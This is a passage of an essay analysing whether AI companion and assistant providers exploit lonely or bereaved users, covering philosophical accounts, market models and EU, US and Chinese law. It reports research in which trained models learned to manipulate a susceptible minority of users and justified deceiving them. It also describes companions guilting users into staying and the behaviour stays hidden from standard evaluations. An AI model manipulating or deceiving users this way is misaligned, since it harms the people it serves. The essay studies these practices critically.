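A standard based on awareness alone would give providers a reason to avoid studying their users. A company would count as exploiting its users' attachment once it had studied that attachment, but a rival that had never studied it would not. Ferguson's negligence condition removes most of the advantage of not knowing, because people who deliberately keep themselves ignorant are usually to blame for their ignorance.

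It also matters who in the company knows. One employee's worry in a Slack channel isn't the company's belief, and someone at a large company is always worried. But a company is negligent if it has no way to get such worries to the people who approve releases. At OpenAI, the doubts did reach the people who approved the release.

Whether a provider has checked its model enough depends on what others have already discovered. Williams and colleagues found that their harmful models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores didn't change at all. Adding safety examples to the training improved the scores, but the harmful behaviour continued. Zhang and colleagues also found that standard tests missed the leniency they had measured. A provider could reasonably have relied on such tests in 2023. Now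 that these results are public, a good score is weak evidence of care, and the provider should compare how its model treats different groups of its own users.

Critics can mistake a pattern in an assistant's conversations for proof that the company planned it. Internal messages, the list of signals used in training, and the results of tests on users are much better evidence of what the company knew.

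### Whether the model could be the exploiter

If no employee wanted the behaviour, one might conclude that the model itself exploited people. Williams and colleagues had one of their trained models write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and quite often it included a willingness to deceive the user for his benefit. In rare cases it contained a harmful motive and no mention of the user's welfare.

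Taken at face value, that looks like intent to manipulate. The researchers are more cautious, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at its answer. Training had also biased the reasoning towards justifying whatever earned a good rating. Even if the reasoning was accurate, a model that thinks it is helping doesn't believe it is wronging anyone. It would then be an exploiter on Ferguson's account only if it were culpably unaware, and it is hard to see how a model could be to blame for unawareness that came from its training.

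The other obstacle is that the model may gain nothing. It doesn't receive the subscription fees. In training, a "reward" is a number that determines how the software adjusts the model, and a high one doesn't obviously make the model better off.

Ehring (2025), in *Must Exploiters Objectively Benefit from Exploitation?*, disputes the claim that an exploiter must benefit objectively, meaning that the dealing promotes his real interests. On a subjective understanding, someone benefits when a dealing helps satisfy a goal or desire he has. Wood's patriot, who blackmails an official for a cause he may die for, seems to benefit only in this sense. If serving a goal is enough, a model with goals of its own could be an exploiter without having any welfare. Whether today's models have goals in that sense is disputed, and a high rate of thumbs-up ratings can't settle the question.

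It seems better to say that the model creates the conditions for exploitation and the provider gains from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same distinction for social systems. A system can make one group vulnerable to another without itself benefiting, and the exploiters are those who do benefit.

Even if a model did qualify as an exploiter, that would not excuse its provider. Suppose a shop pays its salesmen on commission, and one of them learns to prey on the recently bereaved. The salesman is to blame, but so is the owner if he finds out and keeps both the commission scheme and the money. A provider has less excuse than the shop owner because it trained the model.

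## Deciding whether a market or a system can exploit, and who answers for it

Suppose five companies sell AI companions, and all five overcharge their most attached users. Each would lose money if it alone stopped. Critics might conclude that the market exploits lonely people and that it is a mistake to blame any one company. This charge of structural exploitation can mean at least three things.

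Saying that a market or a system exploits can mean that background conditions make people exploitable, as when a town with no social life leaves people with only an app to talk to. It can also mean that a position in the market pushes whoever holds it to exploit. Wollner (2019) defends a view of this kind in *Anonymous exploitation*, arguing that a structure exploits when people in a certain position can't maximise their revenue without taking unfair advantage of others. Or it can mean that the distribution of property in a whole society exploits a group, even if nobody has dealt unfairly with any member of it. The economist John Roemer developed the best-known version of this last view.

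### How background conditions affect the terms

In *Exploitation, Solidarity, and Dignity*, Gilabert gives an example in which a stronger party ends up with 3 and a weaker party with 2 if they make no deal. The stronger party offers a deal that would leave the stronger party with 7 and the weaker party with 3, although a deal that splits the same total 6 and 4 is also possible. The weaker party accepts because 3 is better than 2.

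If the weaker party could get 3.5 without a deal, she would refuse to settle for 3. The stronger party would then do better to offer her 4 and keep 6 than to be left with 3. She gets the better offer because she has an alternative, not because he has become kinder. For a lonely man, the alternative might be a lunch club, or a bus that still runs in the evening. If the council closes the club, a provider can charge him more for a companion without having done anything to him.

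Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue in *Cruel companionship* that this is roughly how the market for AI companions arose. They write that public investment in mental health services and community life has declined, and that companies now sell a private substitute to the people left without support.

Whether such conditions matter to a charge of exploitation is disputed. In *Structural Exploitation*, Zwolinski (2011) argues that background injustice should play "fairly little" part in deciding whether a sweatshop exploits its workers. On this view, the injustice matters in its own right but doesn't usually make the sweatshop, or the multinational that buys from it, specially responsible. By the same reasoning, a provider that charges a fair $8 in a town without a lunch club isn't exploiting anyone, and one that charges $45 can't defend itself by pointing out that the club closed for innocent reasons.

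McKeown, in *Global Structural Exploitation*, objects that judging dealings one at a time misses the pattern. Millions of women migrate from poor countries to rich ones to work as carers and maids. One could ask whether each woman's employer treats her fairly without ever asking why so many women have to take such work. McKeown defines structural exploitation as a forced transfer in which higher-ranking social groups benefit from lower-ranking groups' "productive powers". Gray (2020), in *Rethinking Micro-level Exploitation*, also prefers a structural theory, at least for employment.

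McKeown's definition fits some of the people who work on AI better than it fits users. Susser, in *Exploitation in the Platform Age*, quotes Kenyan technology workers who say many of them watch violent and abusive material all day for less than $2 an hour. Users of AI companions come from every class, and most of them give a provider money or attention, not work. McKeown's complaint about method still applies to users. An investigator who checks subscriptions one at a time may find that each user freely chose the best option he had, and may not notice that the options keep getting worse.

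### Whether users would do better to leave with their data

Roemer's test asks how a group would fare if it left society and took a fair share of the property with it. Call the group S and everyone else S′. In the version Roemer designed for capitalism, S counts as exploited if two conditions hold:

1. S would be better off if it withdrew with its members' own skills and an equal share per head of all the property that can change hands.
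2. S′ would be worse off if it withdrew on the same terms.

If *u* is what a group gets now and *v* is what it would get after withdrawing, the conditions are *v*(S) > *u*(S) and *v*(S′) < *u*(S′).

Suppose 1,000 users each pay $45 a month for a companion worth $105 to them, so each gains $60. Because there are only a handful of owners, dividing the company equally among users and owners would give the users nearly all of it. If the users then ran it themselves at a cost of $8 each, they would each gain $97, and the owners would lose most of their income. Both conditions hold, so the users are exploited.

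But by Roemer's test, the users would be exploited at $8 too, because part of the $8 is a normal profit that they could keep if they owned the service. By the same reasoning, almost any profitable company exploits customers who don't own it. Roemer was criticizing unequal ownership, so this needn't have troubled him, but it makes the test useless for telling a fair provider from an unfair one.

A narrower version does better. For feudalism, Roemer asked whether serfs would gain by leaving with only what already belonged to them. The equivalent for users would be leaving with their own data, meaning their companion's character and its memories of them. If rivals could run the companion and competed for users at $8, each user would gain $37 a month and the provider would lose $37 per user. Users who already paid $8 would gain nothing by leaving, so this version agrees with Wertheimer's competitive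 price. It assumes that the character belongs to the user, which a company that helped create it might dispute.

Jon Elster objects that Roemer's conditions can count one group as exploited by another even if the two have never interacted. An example would be two villages of equal size, on either side of a mountain, whose people have never met. Land in one yields 10 units a head and land in the other yields 2. If all the land were shared equally, everyone would get 6, so the poor village would gain 4 a head and the rich village would lose 4. The poor village therefore meets both of Roemer's conditions for being exploited. The difference may be unjust, but the rich villagers can't have exploited people they have never dealt with. Under the same conditions, a country where nobody uses chatbots could count as exploited by the shareholders of an AI company.

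Roemer proposed a further condition, that S′ would lose something if S left with only what it already owned. Under this condition, the rich village does not exploit the poor one, because it would lose nothing if the poor village left. But if the villages began to play a weekly football match that the rich villagers enjoyed, the rich village would lose something when the poor one left, and would again count as exploiting it. The result does not depend on whether the match, or any other dealing between the villages, is on fair terms.

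Other accounts in this tradition don't treat exploitation as a relation between particular people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes versions on which people are exploited if they do more work in total than went into the goods they consume. On these versions, a user could be exploited because of his day job, regardless of what he paid for his AI companion. That may be a good criticism of an economy, but it doesn't give him a complaint against the companion's provider.

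### How competition pushes firms to exploit

If exploiters must gain, a market can't literally exploit anyone. According to the encyclopedia, systems create the conditions for exploitation but don't gain from it themselves. Gilabert allows the exploiter to be a loose coalition of people, so it can make sense to say that an industry exploits its customers, as long as someone gains.

This objection leaves Wollner's claim about positions mostly intact. The head of a companion company may gain from lonely users only because competitors would ruin the company if it behaved better. Kuch's *The market, competition, and structural exploitation* explains how decent people could end up in that position.

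A firm that gains customers or revenue by exploiting people puts pressure on its rivals to do the same, because they may lose their businesses and livelihoods if they don't catch up. A doctor who takes bribes puts no such pressure on other doctors. One desperate or unscrupulous firm is enough to start this. Kuch adds that competition wears down people's standards in small steps. Firms begin with misleading advertisements, then look for gaps in the law, and may end up breaking it. A butcher who sees a rival selling unusually cheap meat may assume that the rival is mixing in rotten meat, and use this as an excuse to do the same.

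This could happen with companion apps. One app might start pleading with people who say goodbye, and its average session gets longer. The staff of a second app think pleading goes too far, but they add "You're leaving already?" because it seems harmless by comparison. A year later that line is normal, and someone suggests having the companion sulk when people leave.

Many economists expect competition to have the opposite effect, since rivals can undercut a firm that overcharges. Kuch replies that entering a market is often expensive, and that new products keep creating new ways to take advantage of people. With AI companions, competition also protects new users much better than attached ones, and a company may use its earnings from attached users to offer new users a low price.

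Wollner's account leaves open how strong the pressure has to be. A firm that must take unfair advantage of people to maximize its profit may still be able to survive without doing so. Flourish, for example, operates without emotional appeals, though that doesn't show that such an app can grow. Avoiding closure is a better excuse for exploiting people than avoiding lower earnings, which is a weak one. Kuch doesn't think either clears a firm of blame. He argues that nobody should rely on individual firms' good intentions to prevent exploitation.

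### Why an honest firm can fail to win customers

Kuch gives the cheap printer that needs expensive ink as an example of mild exploitation. The economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson modeled such hidden add-on prices and showed why competition may not get rid of them, even when any firm is free to tell customers about them.

Suppose it costs a hotel $100 to provide a room. The hotel also sells drinks and other extras, which cost it almost nothing, and guests will pay up to $20 for them. Half the guests are naive. They don't think about extras when they book, and they end up paying the $20. The other half know about the extras and bring their own, which costs them $5 in money and trouble. Hotels compete until they only break even. Since the average guest spends $10 on extras, the price of a room falls to $90.

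One hotel now considers pricing honestly, by charging $100 with the extras included and advertising that its rivals' guests end up paying $110.

| | Hotel with hidden extras | Honest hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Naive guest | $90 + $20 = $110 | $100 |
| Informed guest | $90 + $5 = $95 | $100 |

The honest hotel is better for naive guests, but a guest who reads its advertisement learns that he can book the rival's $90 room and bring his own drinks, so he goes to the rival. The honest hotel has paid for an advertisement that saves other hotels' guests money and brings it no customers. A hotel with a $90 room also has no financial reason to warn its own guests, because it would lose $10 on each guest who listened and stopped spending $20.

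Hotels can keep hiding the price in this example because the $10 discount on the room is larger than the $5 it costs to avoid the extras. In general, hiding the price lasts only if the share of naive customers multiplied by the price of the add-on exceeds the cost of avoiding the add-on. If only one guest in ten were naive, the room would cost $98, an informed guest would pay $103 in all, and the honest hotel would win his business at $100.

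Hotels in this market make no profit overall, but they still make $10 on each naive guest. That money goes to informed guests, who each pay $10 less than the hotel spends on them. So competition has passed the gain from exploitation on to other customers without ending the exploitation.

### Whether engagement in AI products works the same way

Some companion apps sell extras that closely fit the model. Muldoon and Parke describe unrequested voice messages that users had to pay to hear. The messages came with a note that it felt "a bit intimate" to send one. Few people would anticipate such a charge when they download an app.

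Suppose a companion costs $10 a month to run, and half of its users spend $16 a month on messages and virtual gifts they hadn't expected to buy. Those purchases average $8 per user, so competition would bring the subscription down to $2. An honest rival that charged $10 for everything would, like the honest hotel, lose informed users who could easily ignore the requests to buy extras and pay only the $2.

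But being warned about the requests doesn't make them easy to refuse. If refusing a companion he loves would cause a user distress that he would pay $12 a month to avoid, the cheap app effectively costs him $14 a month, and he should choose the honest one. Attachment therefore gives honest providers a way to win customers that honest hotels lack. It works only if people know in advance how attached they will become, and new users usually don't.

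Free apps that carry advertising take users' time instead of their money, and they obscure this. Informed users may prefer such an app to a paid one if they can close it when they want to. Even the most effective appeal in the farewell experiments kept users for less than an extra minute and a half, so ignoring it would save little time in any one conversation. A provider that stopped making such appeals would lose advertising revenue and might attract hardly anyone by announcing it. This is the trap in the model, and it is strongest when each user loses little.

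A flat subscription can reverse the pattern. If half of an assistant's subscribers use $5 worth of computing a month, half use $35 worth, and everyone pays $20, the company breaks even. If it tells the light users that the free version would be enough for them, they leave, and it loses $15 a month on everyone who stays, so it has a good reason not to tell them. Its silence costs the light users money, which subsidizes heavy users such as the lonely man who talks to the assistant all night.

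### The power to change a companion

Other structural accounts of companions focus less on prices. When Luka removed erotic role-play from its companion app Replika in February 2023, people who had talked to the same companion for months or years found it "cold" and "distant". Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, uses this case to argue that there is something wrong with how companies arrange such relationships, even if they never make a harmful change.

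If a friend turns cold, you can ask her why, and she has to answer for it or lose some of your trust. A Replika user could ask his companion why it had changed, but Luka had made that decision, and nobody can confront Luka by talking to a Replika. Lange says a provider has "unilateral relationship revision power" when it can rewrite how an AI system interacts with someone and does so from outside the interaction, where the user can't hold it to account.

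Lange compares this to *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano feeds Christian the words that win Roxane's love. Even if Roxane knew about the arrangement, she couldn't hold Christian to the words, because they aren't his, and she wouldn't be in a relationship with Cyrano either. Likewise, users who are told that a company controls their companion still have nobody inside the relationship who can keep the companion's promises or apologise for breaking them.

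The power isn't wrong by itself, since a novelist does nothing wrong by killing a character readers love. Lange argues that a companion provider does wrong by designing its product to make people expect commitment and safety, as they would from a friend, while keeping an arrangement that can't meet those expectations. He thinks this counts heavily against such designs, though other reasons could outweigh it. Someone who runs a companion on their own computer and controls how it behaves avoids the problem.

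This is a different wrong from exploitation. A non-profit could commit it, and so could a company that never raised its prices or upset anyone. Lange thinks profiting from users' expectations makes the design harder to justify, but profit isn't what makes it wrong. He also distinguishes the wrong from domination, since a provider could have the same power over users without encouraging them to expect a relationship.

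The Replika update shows why the difference matters. Luka removed a feature premium subscribers were paying for, and it is hard to see what the company gained from their distress. Subscribers could complain that Luka had encouraged them to rely on a companion and then changed it without asking. Those who had paid in advance for the feature also had an ordinary consumer complaint. Neither complaint depends on Luka having profited from their attachment.

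But a provider can use the same power to exploit people. The company that ran the imitation of the widow's husband did so when it threatened to end her conversations with it unless she paid $300 a month. An investigator who finds that a provider can change or remove a companion at will should therefore also ask whether anyone has ever paid the provider not to do so.

Lange's argument is most convincing for people who treat their companion as a friend. Users who think of it as a game may not have formed the expectations that come with friendship. Lange replies that the design produces these expectations even in people who know they are talking to a machine, but this is a psychological claim that is surely truer of some users than others. He extends a weaker version of the argument to general assistants whose providers can foresee that people will use them for company and do nothing about it.

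### Cruel companionship and false friends

Muldoon and Parke allege exploitation. Their term "cruel companionship" adapts "cruel optimism", the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's term for pursuing something that promises happiness but gets in its way. They think AI companions encourage attachment, leave the company in complete control, and can replace the human relationships users need. They call the result an "engagement-wellbeing paradox", in which developers can profit from prolonging the loneliness they claim to relieve.

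Their evidence that companies seek out vulnerable people is fairly strong. They reproduce advertisements for Replika and say the company explicitly targeted lonely men and people who had experienced childhood trauma. They also cite a study of the app's Google Play reviews, which found roughly 800 reports of companions introducing unwanted sexual content and ignoring requests to stop.

So far, the financial incentive is weaker than the paradox suggests. Muldoon and Parke cite an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about three cents per hour of use from subscriptions, and could earn five times as much with advertising. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours a day would bring in about $1.80 a month from subscriptions, or $9 with advertising. Advertising would give companies a much stronger reason to keep users talking.

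The main thing the argument lacks is an account of the terms of the exchange. Dating agencies also advertise to lonely people, but they exploit their customers only if they charge too much or treat them unfairly in some other way. Muldoon and Parke put more weight on harm. If companion apps do leave people lonelier, as they did in the large French trial, the exploitation is harmful and the fairness of the price matters less. Other trials found no such effect, so Muldoon and Parke's charge is better supported against particular practices, such as the locked voice messages, than against companion apps in general. They exclude general assistants because the companies that make them have different financial incentives.

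Two of their other complaints aren't about exploiting users. One is that a companion can't understand or care about anyone. This may make it a poor substitute for a friend, but a novel can't care about its readers either, and that doesn't make it exploitative. The other is that docile, feminised and racially stereotyped characters reinforce old prejudices. If so, the people wronged are women and minorities who may never have used the apps.

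Some critics also describe a "fake friend dilemma", in which a person trusts an assistant that seems to be on his side but serves goals that conflict with his own. For example, an assistant might recommend a particular mattress because the manufacturer had paid, and present this as friendly advice. The complaint is mainly about betrayed trust and hidden influence, so it belongs with manipulation. It becomes a complaint about exploitation if the provider uses that trust to get unfair terms, such as by steering people towards overpriced loans.

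### Who exploits and who merely benefits

Malmqvist and Szigeti, in *Exploitation and Joint Action*, offer a way to avoid concluding that everyone who gains from an exploitative system is an exploiter. That conclusion might seem to follow if exploiters must gain and the system spreads the gains widely. In the hotel example, it would make exploiters of guests who had remembered to bring their own drinks.

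They imagine an elderly man who hires a migrant woman to do his housework. She badly needs the income, so he offers her very little, and she accepts. The man exploits her. His adult son benefits too, in one of three ways:

- **The fortunate son** receives some of the money his father saved as a gift, and has no idea where it came from.
- **The exacting son** keeps demanding money. When his father says that running the house costs too much, he tells him to cut his costs and says he doesn't care how. He later takes the money, knowing how his father saved it.
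- **The son at home** suggested hiring the woman, interprets between her and his father, and enjoys the meals she cooks.

The fortunate son is innocent. The exacting son is to blame for encouraging the exploitation and profiting from it, but Malmqvist and Szigeti don't think he exploits the woman himself, since he doesn't deal with her or plan how his father will save the money. The son at home does exploit her, because he and his father do it together, even though his father sets her wages.

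They take their account of acting together from the philosopher Michael Bratman. On his account, each person must intend that they carry out the activity jointly, including the other's part in it. Each must also adjust what he does to what the other is doing, and all of this must be common knowledge between them. A shop assistant who sells a gun to someone he knows is planning a murder contributes to the killing, but he doesn't carry it out jointly with the killer unless he shares the plan.

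The provider that sets an AI companion's unfair terms is in the father's position. The provider is usually the company that deploys the product, and it may have licensed the underlying model from a separate developer. The other parties could be in the position of any of the sons.

| Party | Merely benefits | Knowingly contributes | Exploits jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Charges a standard fee, with no reason to suspect unfair terms | Learns that the provider overcharges bereaved users and keeps supplying it | Helps to adjust the companion so that attached users will pay more |
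| Advertiser | Sells tents to people who want tents | Pays for longer sessions, knowing that the app gets them through guilt | Works with the provider to find desperate users and sell to them on unfair terms |
| Investor | Owns shares through a pension fund | Demands faster growth, knows what this is likely to involve, and doesn't care | Helps to plan a price rise for users who can't bear to leave |

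An advertiser can also exploit people itself. A lender that charges desperate borrowers far too much exploits them no matter who carries its advertisements, and the provider may then be the one contributing to the exploitation.

It isn't always clear that advertisers gain from users, and Susser sets out two views. Shoshana Zuboff argues that companies use what they learn about people to steer them into buying things, so advertisers gain at users' expense. Tim Hwang argues that targeted advertisements mostly don't work, so advertisers are paying for services that everyone else uses for free. If Hwang is right, the platform still gains, but most advertisers are closer to victims than to exploiters.

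Investors are harder to classify when they fund a product that loses money. Susser argues that Uber used venture capital to undercut its competitors and drive them out of business, which left drivers with fewer alternatives. One investor in a cheap AI companion might expect computing costs to fall, so the price can stay low. Another might expect to recover the losses by raising the price once users are too attached to leave. Only the second investor's plan depends on exploiting people. Pitch documents and board minutes may show which kind of investor the company had.

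Malmqvist and Szigeti use intention to decide who else is an exploiter once a dealing is already exploitative. They don't claim that exploitation requires an intention to exploit, so their point is separate from the dispute between Steiner and Ferguson over the exploiter's state of mind. The people involved needn't think of their plan as exploitation. The father and son at home, for example, only want cheap housework. If a developer and a provider together train a companion to keep people talking, and it unexpectedly learns to prey on the bereaved, that alone doesn't make them joint exploiters. They become joint exploiters if they find out and agree to keep the behaviour and the unfair income it brings.

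The distinctions affect what each party owes. Someone who innocently benefited may have a duty to help put things right once he learns the truth, though philosophers disagree about whether benefiting is enough to create one. A knowing contributor like the exacting son may have to give up the money, and probably pass it on to the victim. Joint exploiters should also admit what they did together, apologise, and help each other repair it. They don't necessarily owe more money. The exacting son may have to pay more than the son at home, because he received cash while the son at home received clean rooms and dinners.

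These duties are especially useful when the main exploiter can't pay. If a provider systematically overcharged attached users and then went bankrupt, a developer that had helped plan the pricing would still owe those users something, even if it had made little from the arrangement. A company that took over the service and kept the unfair terms would become an exploiter itself.

The five companies that overcharge their attached users are competitors, and each is responsible for how it treats its own customers. Doing the same thing at the same time doesn't make the exploitation joint. But if the companies agreed not to let users move their companions from one service to another, they would share responsibility for what all five charged, because each would be helping the others keep customers who couldn't leave.

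## Choosing a response: prohibition, limits on terms, duties and design

The lonely man would have good reason to object to a ban on the $45 companion, even if its provider exploits him. The companion is worth $105 a month to him, so a ban would cost him the $60 he gains each month to spare him an overcharge of $37.

Cases like his are why Wertheimer separated the moral weight of exploitation from its moral force. The state can have little reason to forbid a seriously wrongful deal if the ban would hurt the person wronged, yet it may have good reason to forbid a much smaller wrong that the company can easily stop committing.

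### When intervention leaves the user better off

A ban on unfair terms helps the man if the provider then offers a fair deal, but he is worse off if it stops selling. Suppose a law capped the price at $8. If the provider kept selling, the man would gain $97 a month instead of $60. The provider would keep selling if $8 covered its costs, since a normal profit is better than none. But if the regulator had overlooked some costs and the provider needed $12 to break even, it would withdraw the companion, and the cap would have the same effect as banning it.

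Two other limits on terms don't require anyone to know the right price. One gives users the right to take a companion's character and memories to another firm, so that rivals compete for attached users. The other bars firms from charging existing users more than new ones for the same service. A firm that wanted to overcharge its attached users would then have to raise everyone's price, and would lose newcomers. This rule would also end introductory discounts, which is a real but modest drawback.

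The case for prohibition is stronger when exploitation is harmful, but even then a ban can hurt people who already use the product. The man whose jealous companion drove his friends away is $20 a month worse off than before he started using it. If a regulator shut the companion down, he would be $80 a month worse off, because his friends wouldn't come back. The ban would protect only people who hadn't started using the companion yet. A regulator would do better to stop the jealous behaviour at once and let existing users keep their companions while they find other company.

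| What an investigation finds | Response that fits best | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative design, but no unfair gain | Remove the design | Removing the warmth people came for as well |
| Unfair terms, though the user gains overall | Refunds, portability, limits on price rises | The provider withdraws the product |
| Dependence that the design produced | Change the design; give notice and help to people who leave | A sudden change distresses attached users |
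| Users worse off than with no dealing, because of one feature | Ban the feature | The provider finds a substitute for it |
| Users worse off, and no safer version is possible | Ban new sales and phase out old ones | People who were doing well lose the product too |

The last finding is hard to establish. The large French trial is evidence that some AI conversations leave people lonelier on average, but it doesn't show that every possible AI companion would. A regulator could reasonably act on weaker evidence to protect children, because they are less able to judge what they are agreeing to.

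### What the EU bans

The European Union's AI Act contains two bans directly relevant to AI companions, one on manipulation and one on exploiting vulnerabilities. Both have applied since February 2, 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Companies that break them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* recommend reading the bans narrowly because the fines are so high.

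| Element | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it | The same |
| What the system does | Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Whom the ban protects | Anyone | People with those vulnerabilities |
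| Behaviour | The objective or the effect is to distort it materially | The same |
| Judgement | The technique appreciably impairs an informed decision, and the person decides differently as a result | No separate requirement |
| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | The same |

Every element must be present, with a plausible causal link between them. The European Commission explains that the second ban doesn't mention impaired judgement because the vulnerabilities it lists already make it harder for people to protect themselves.

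Neither ban requires intent. The original proposal covered only systems meant to change behaviour, but the final text added those that have that effect, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission applies the phrase "purposefully manipulative" even to systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data, or because people's ratings reward those techniques, whatever the provider wanted. A chatbot that learned to manipulate a susceptible 2% of its users, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, could therefore fall under the first ban.

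Providers have a partial defence. The Commission doesn't count a technique as purposefully manipulative if the manipulation is incidental and the provider took appropriate steps to prevent harm. It also thinks that a system with an accidental bias against poor people doesn't automatically exploit them, but a provider does if it knows of the likely harm and fails to correct the system. In practice the result is close to Ferguson's view, because a provider can break the law without meaning to but has a much better defence if it took care.

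### Why loneliness falls outside the second ban

The European Commission says a "specific social or economic situation" means something like extreme poverty or membership of an ethnic minority, and can include temporary troubles such as unemployment or heavy debt. The Commission explicitly excludes loneliness, because anyone can be lonely. By the same reasoning, the widow's grief doesn't count.

Some lonely people will qualify for another reason. A user with a long-term mental illness may count as disabled, and a user deep in debt may count because of the debt. Age is less straightforward, because the vulnerability must be due to the person's age. A provider that exploits an 80-year-old's failing memory is covered, but one that exploits his loneliness may not be, if a 40-year-old could be lonely in the same way.

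This is an odd place to draw the line for companion products, since loneliness is the vulnerability they are most likely to profit from. The Commission suggests that exploiting loneliness may fall under the first ban instead, but then someone must prove that the provider used a manipulative or deceptive technique, and exploitation can happen without one.

Two of the Commission's examples show how the first ban applies to companion apps. The ban covers the kind of harm illustrated by an app that uses human-like features and emotional cues to make people dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour and could lead to suicidal behaviour. It does not cover an app that uses similar features to be more appealing, without other manipulation likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. Most of the disputed products fall between these two examples.

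### Why mutually beneficial exploitation escapes

The European Commission defines exploitation as making use of a vulnerability in a way that harms the exploited person or someone else. Harm is part of this legal meaning, as in Buchanan's definition but not Wertheimer's. The seller of water in the desert therefore wouldn't be exploiting the buyer, and the provider of the $45 companion wouldn't be exploiting the man if he is better off with it.

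An overcharge is arguably a financial harm in itself, measured against a fair price. The Commission comes close to this view when it discusses insurers that use AI to charge people on low incomes more for the same cover. But the harm must be significant for each individual. The lonely man loses $37 a month, or $444 a year. That might be significant for someone on disability benefits, but it wouldn't be for most subscribers, even if the provider took the same amount from a million of them.

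The widow loses $285 a month, or $3,420 a year, which could easily count as significant. But the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities doesn't cover her provider, because the provider used no manipulative technique and grief isn't one of the vulnerabilities listed. The clearest case of exploitation between a provider and a user is therefore legal under the ban.

The company avoids the prohibition for some reason other than her consent. *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, a guide to the law, lists no exemptions based on consent. Consent can still affect whether an influence is manipulative at all. The Commission's example is a language course that uses subliminal techniques on learners who know about them and have freely agreed.

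Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, thinks the law will also miss much of the harm it is meant to cover. A chatbot can worsen someone's state of mind over months through conversations that each seem insignificant. Krook accepts that the Act covers harm that builds up over time, but an investigator would have to separate the chatbot's effect from that of everything else in the person's life. Krook also doubts that labels help, because there is some evidence that telling people they are talking to an AI makes them trust it more.

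EU consumer law may be more useful to the widow. The European Commission notes that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has no threshold of significant harm. Under the directive, one sign of an aggressive practice is that a trader knowingly exploits a misfortune grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. This covers grief, and the widow's provider had studied its bereaved customers. The provider's best defence would be that her judgement wasn't impaired, because she thought about the price calmly for a week. If she won, she could end the contract or seek the price reduction she needs.

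### Unconscionability and undue influence

Contract law has dealt with unfair bargains for much longer than AI law has, and its remedies are milder than a ban. A court can cancel a contract, strike out one term or reduce what someone owes.

American courts may refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract. In *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture* (1965), a federal appeals court described unconscionability as one side's lack of meaningful choice together with terms that unreasonably favour the other. In *Jones v. Star Credit* (1969), a couple on welfare had agreed to buy a freezer worth at most $300 for $900, which credit charges and other extras raised to over $1,200. After they had paid about $620, a New York court let them keep the freezer and pay nothing more.

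That remedy fits mutually beneficial exploitation well, because the couple kept the freezer they wanted. The court also used the freezer's ordinary retail value as its benchmark, much as Wertheimer would. By that standard the $45 companion looks worse than the freezer, since it costs more than five times the competitive price.

An attached user would have trouble with the timing, however, because courts judge whether a contract was unconscionable when the parties made it. The lonely man could have chosen any of a dozen rivals on his first day, before he became attached. He would have to argue that each price rise was a new agreement and that he no longer had a meaningful choice when he accepted it.

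Undue influence is closer to manipulation. In English law, a court presumes it when one person placed trust in another and then made a deal with them that calls for an explanation. The trusted party must then show that the other decided freely, for example after independent advice. A necklace for a chatbot is too small a purchase to call for explanation, but a larger sum might. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) describes a reported case in which a man paid $10,000 for extras in an artificial-girlfriend app.

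The husband trusted the girlfriend, but the money went to the company, so to apply the doctrine a court would have to treat the character's influence as the company's. This seems right, since the company built the character and decides how it behaves, but the doctrine developed around priests, solicitors and relatives who spoke for themselves.

The nearest precedent is perhaps an Australian case, *Louth v Diprose* (1992). A solicitor was infatuated with a woman who didn't love him. She created a false atmosphere of crisis about losing her home and threatened suicide, and he bought her a house. The High Court upheld a ruling that she must give up the house. As a lawyer, he understood what he was signing, but his emotional dependence put him at a special disadvantage, which she had exploited. An AI companion that invents a crisis to sell upgrades would be doing something similar for its provider.

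These doctrines do little for a person who has lost $37 a month, because a lawsuit would cost him far more than he could win. They are more likely to help if a regulator or a large group of users brings the claim.

### Companion laws in California, New York and China

The first American laws on AI companions deal mainly with disclosure and the risk of suicide. New York's law took effect on November 5, 2025. Operators must tell users that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start and at least every three hours in a long session. They must also have a procedure for responding when someone expresses suicidal thoughts. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

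California's SB 243 has applied since January 1, 2026. The operator of a companion chatbot must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must publish its procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break, and try to prevent the chatbot from showing them sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

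An earlier version of the bill would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals and from encouraging them to use the product more. Legislators dropped this requirement before the bill passed. It came closer than the rest of the bill to addressing exploitation, because it concerned how a provider creates the need it profits from.

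China's internet regulator proposed much broader duties in draft rules of December 2025. The draft would bar providers from making it a design goal to replace human contact or encourage dependence. It would also require them to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and to give notice before withdrawing a service. When a user asked to leave an emotional companion, the provider would have to end the conversation and could not use further interaction to keep them there. This exit rule would prohibit all five of the appeals that kept people talking in the farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. It would also prohibit some harmless replies, such as asking whether the user wants to save a story before leaving.

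The Chinese draft addressed produced dependence, which the two American laws largely don't address. But the widow's provider could comply with all the rules described here and still charge her $300. Its companion would remind her every three hours that it wasn't human, but this wouldn't tell her anything new.

### What the lawsuits allege

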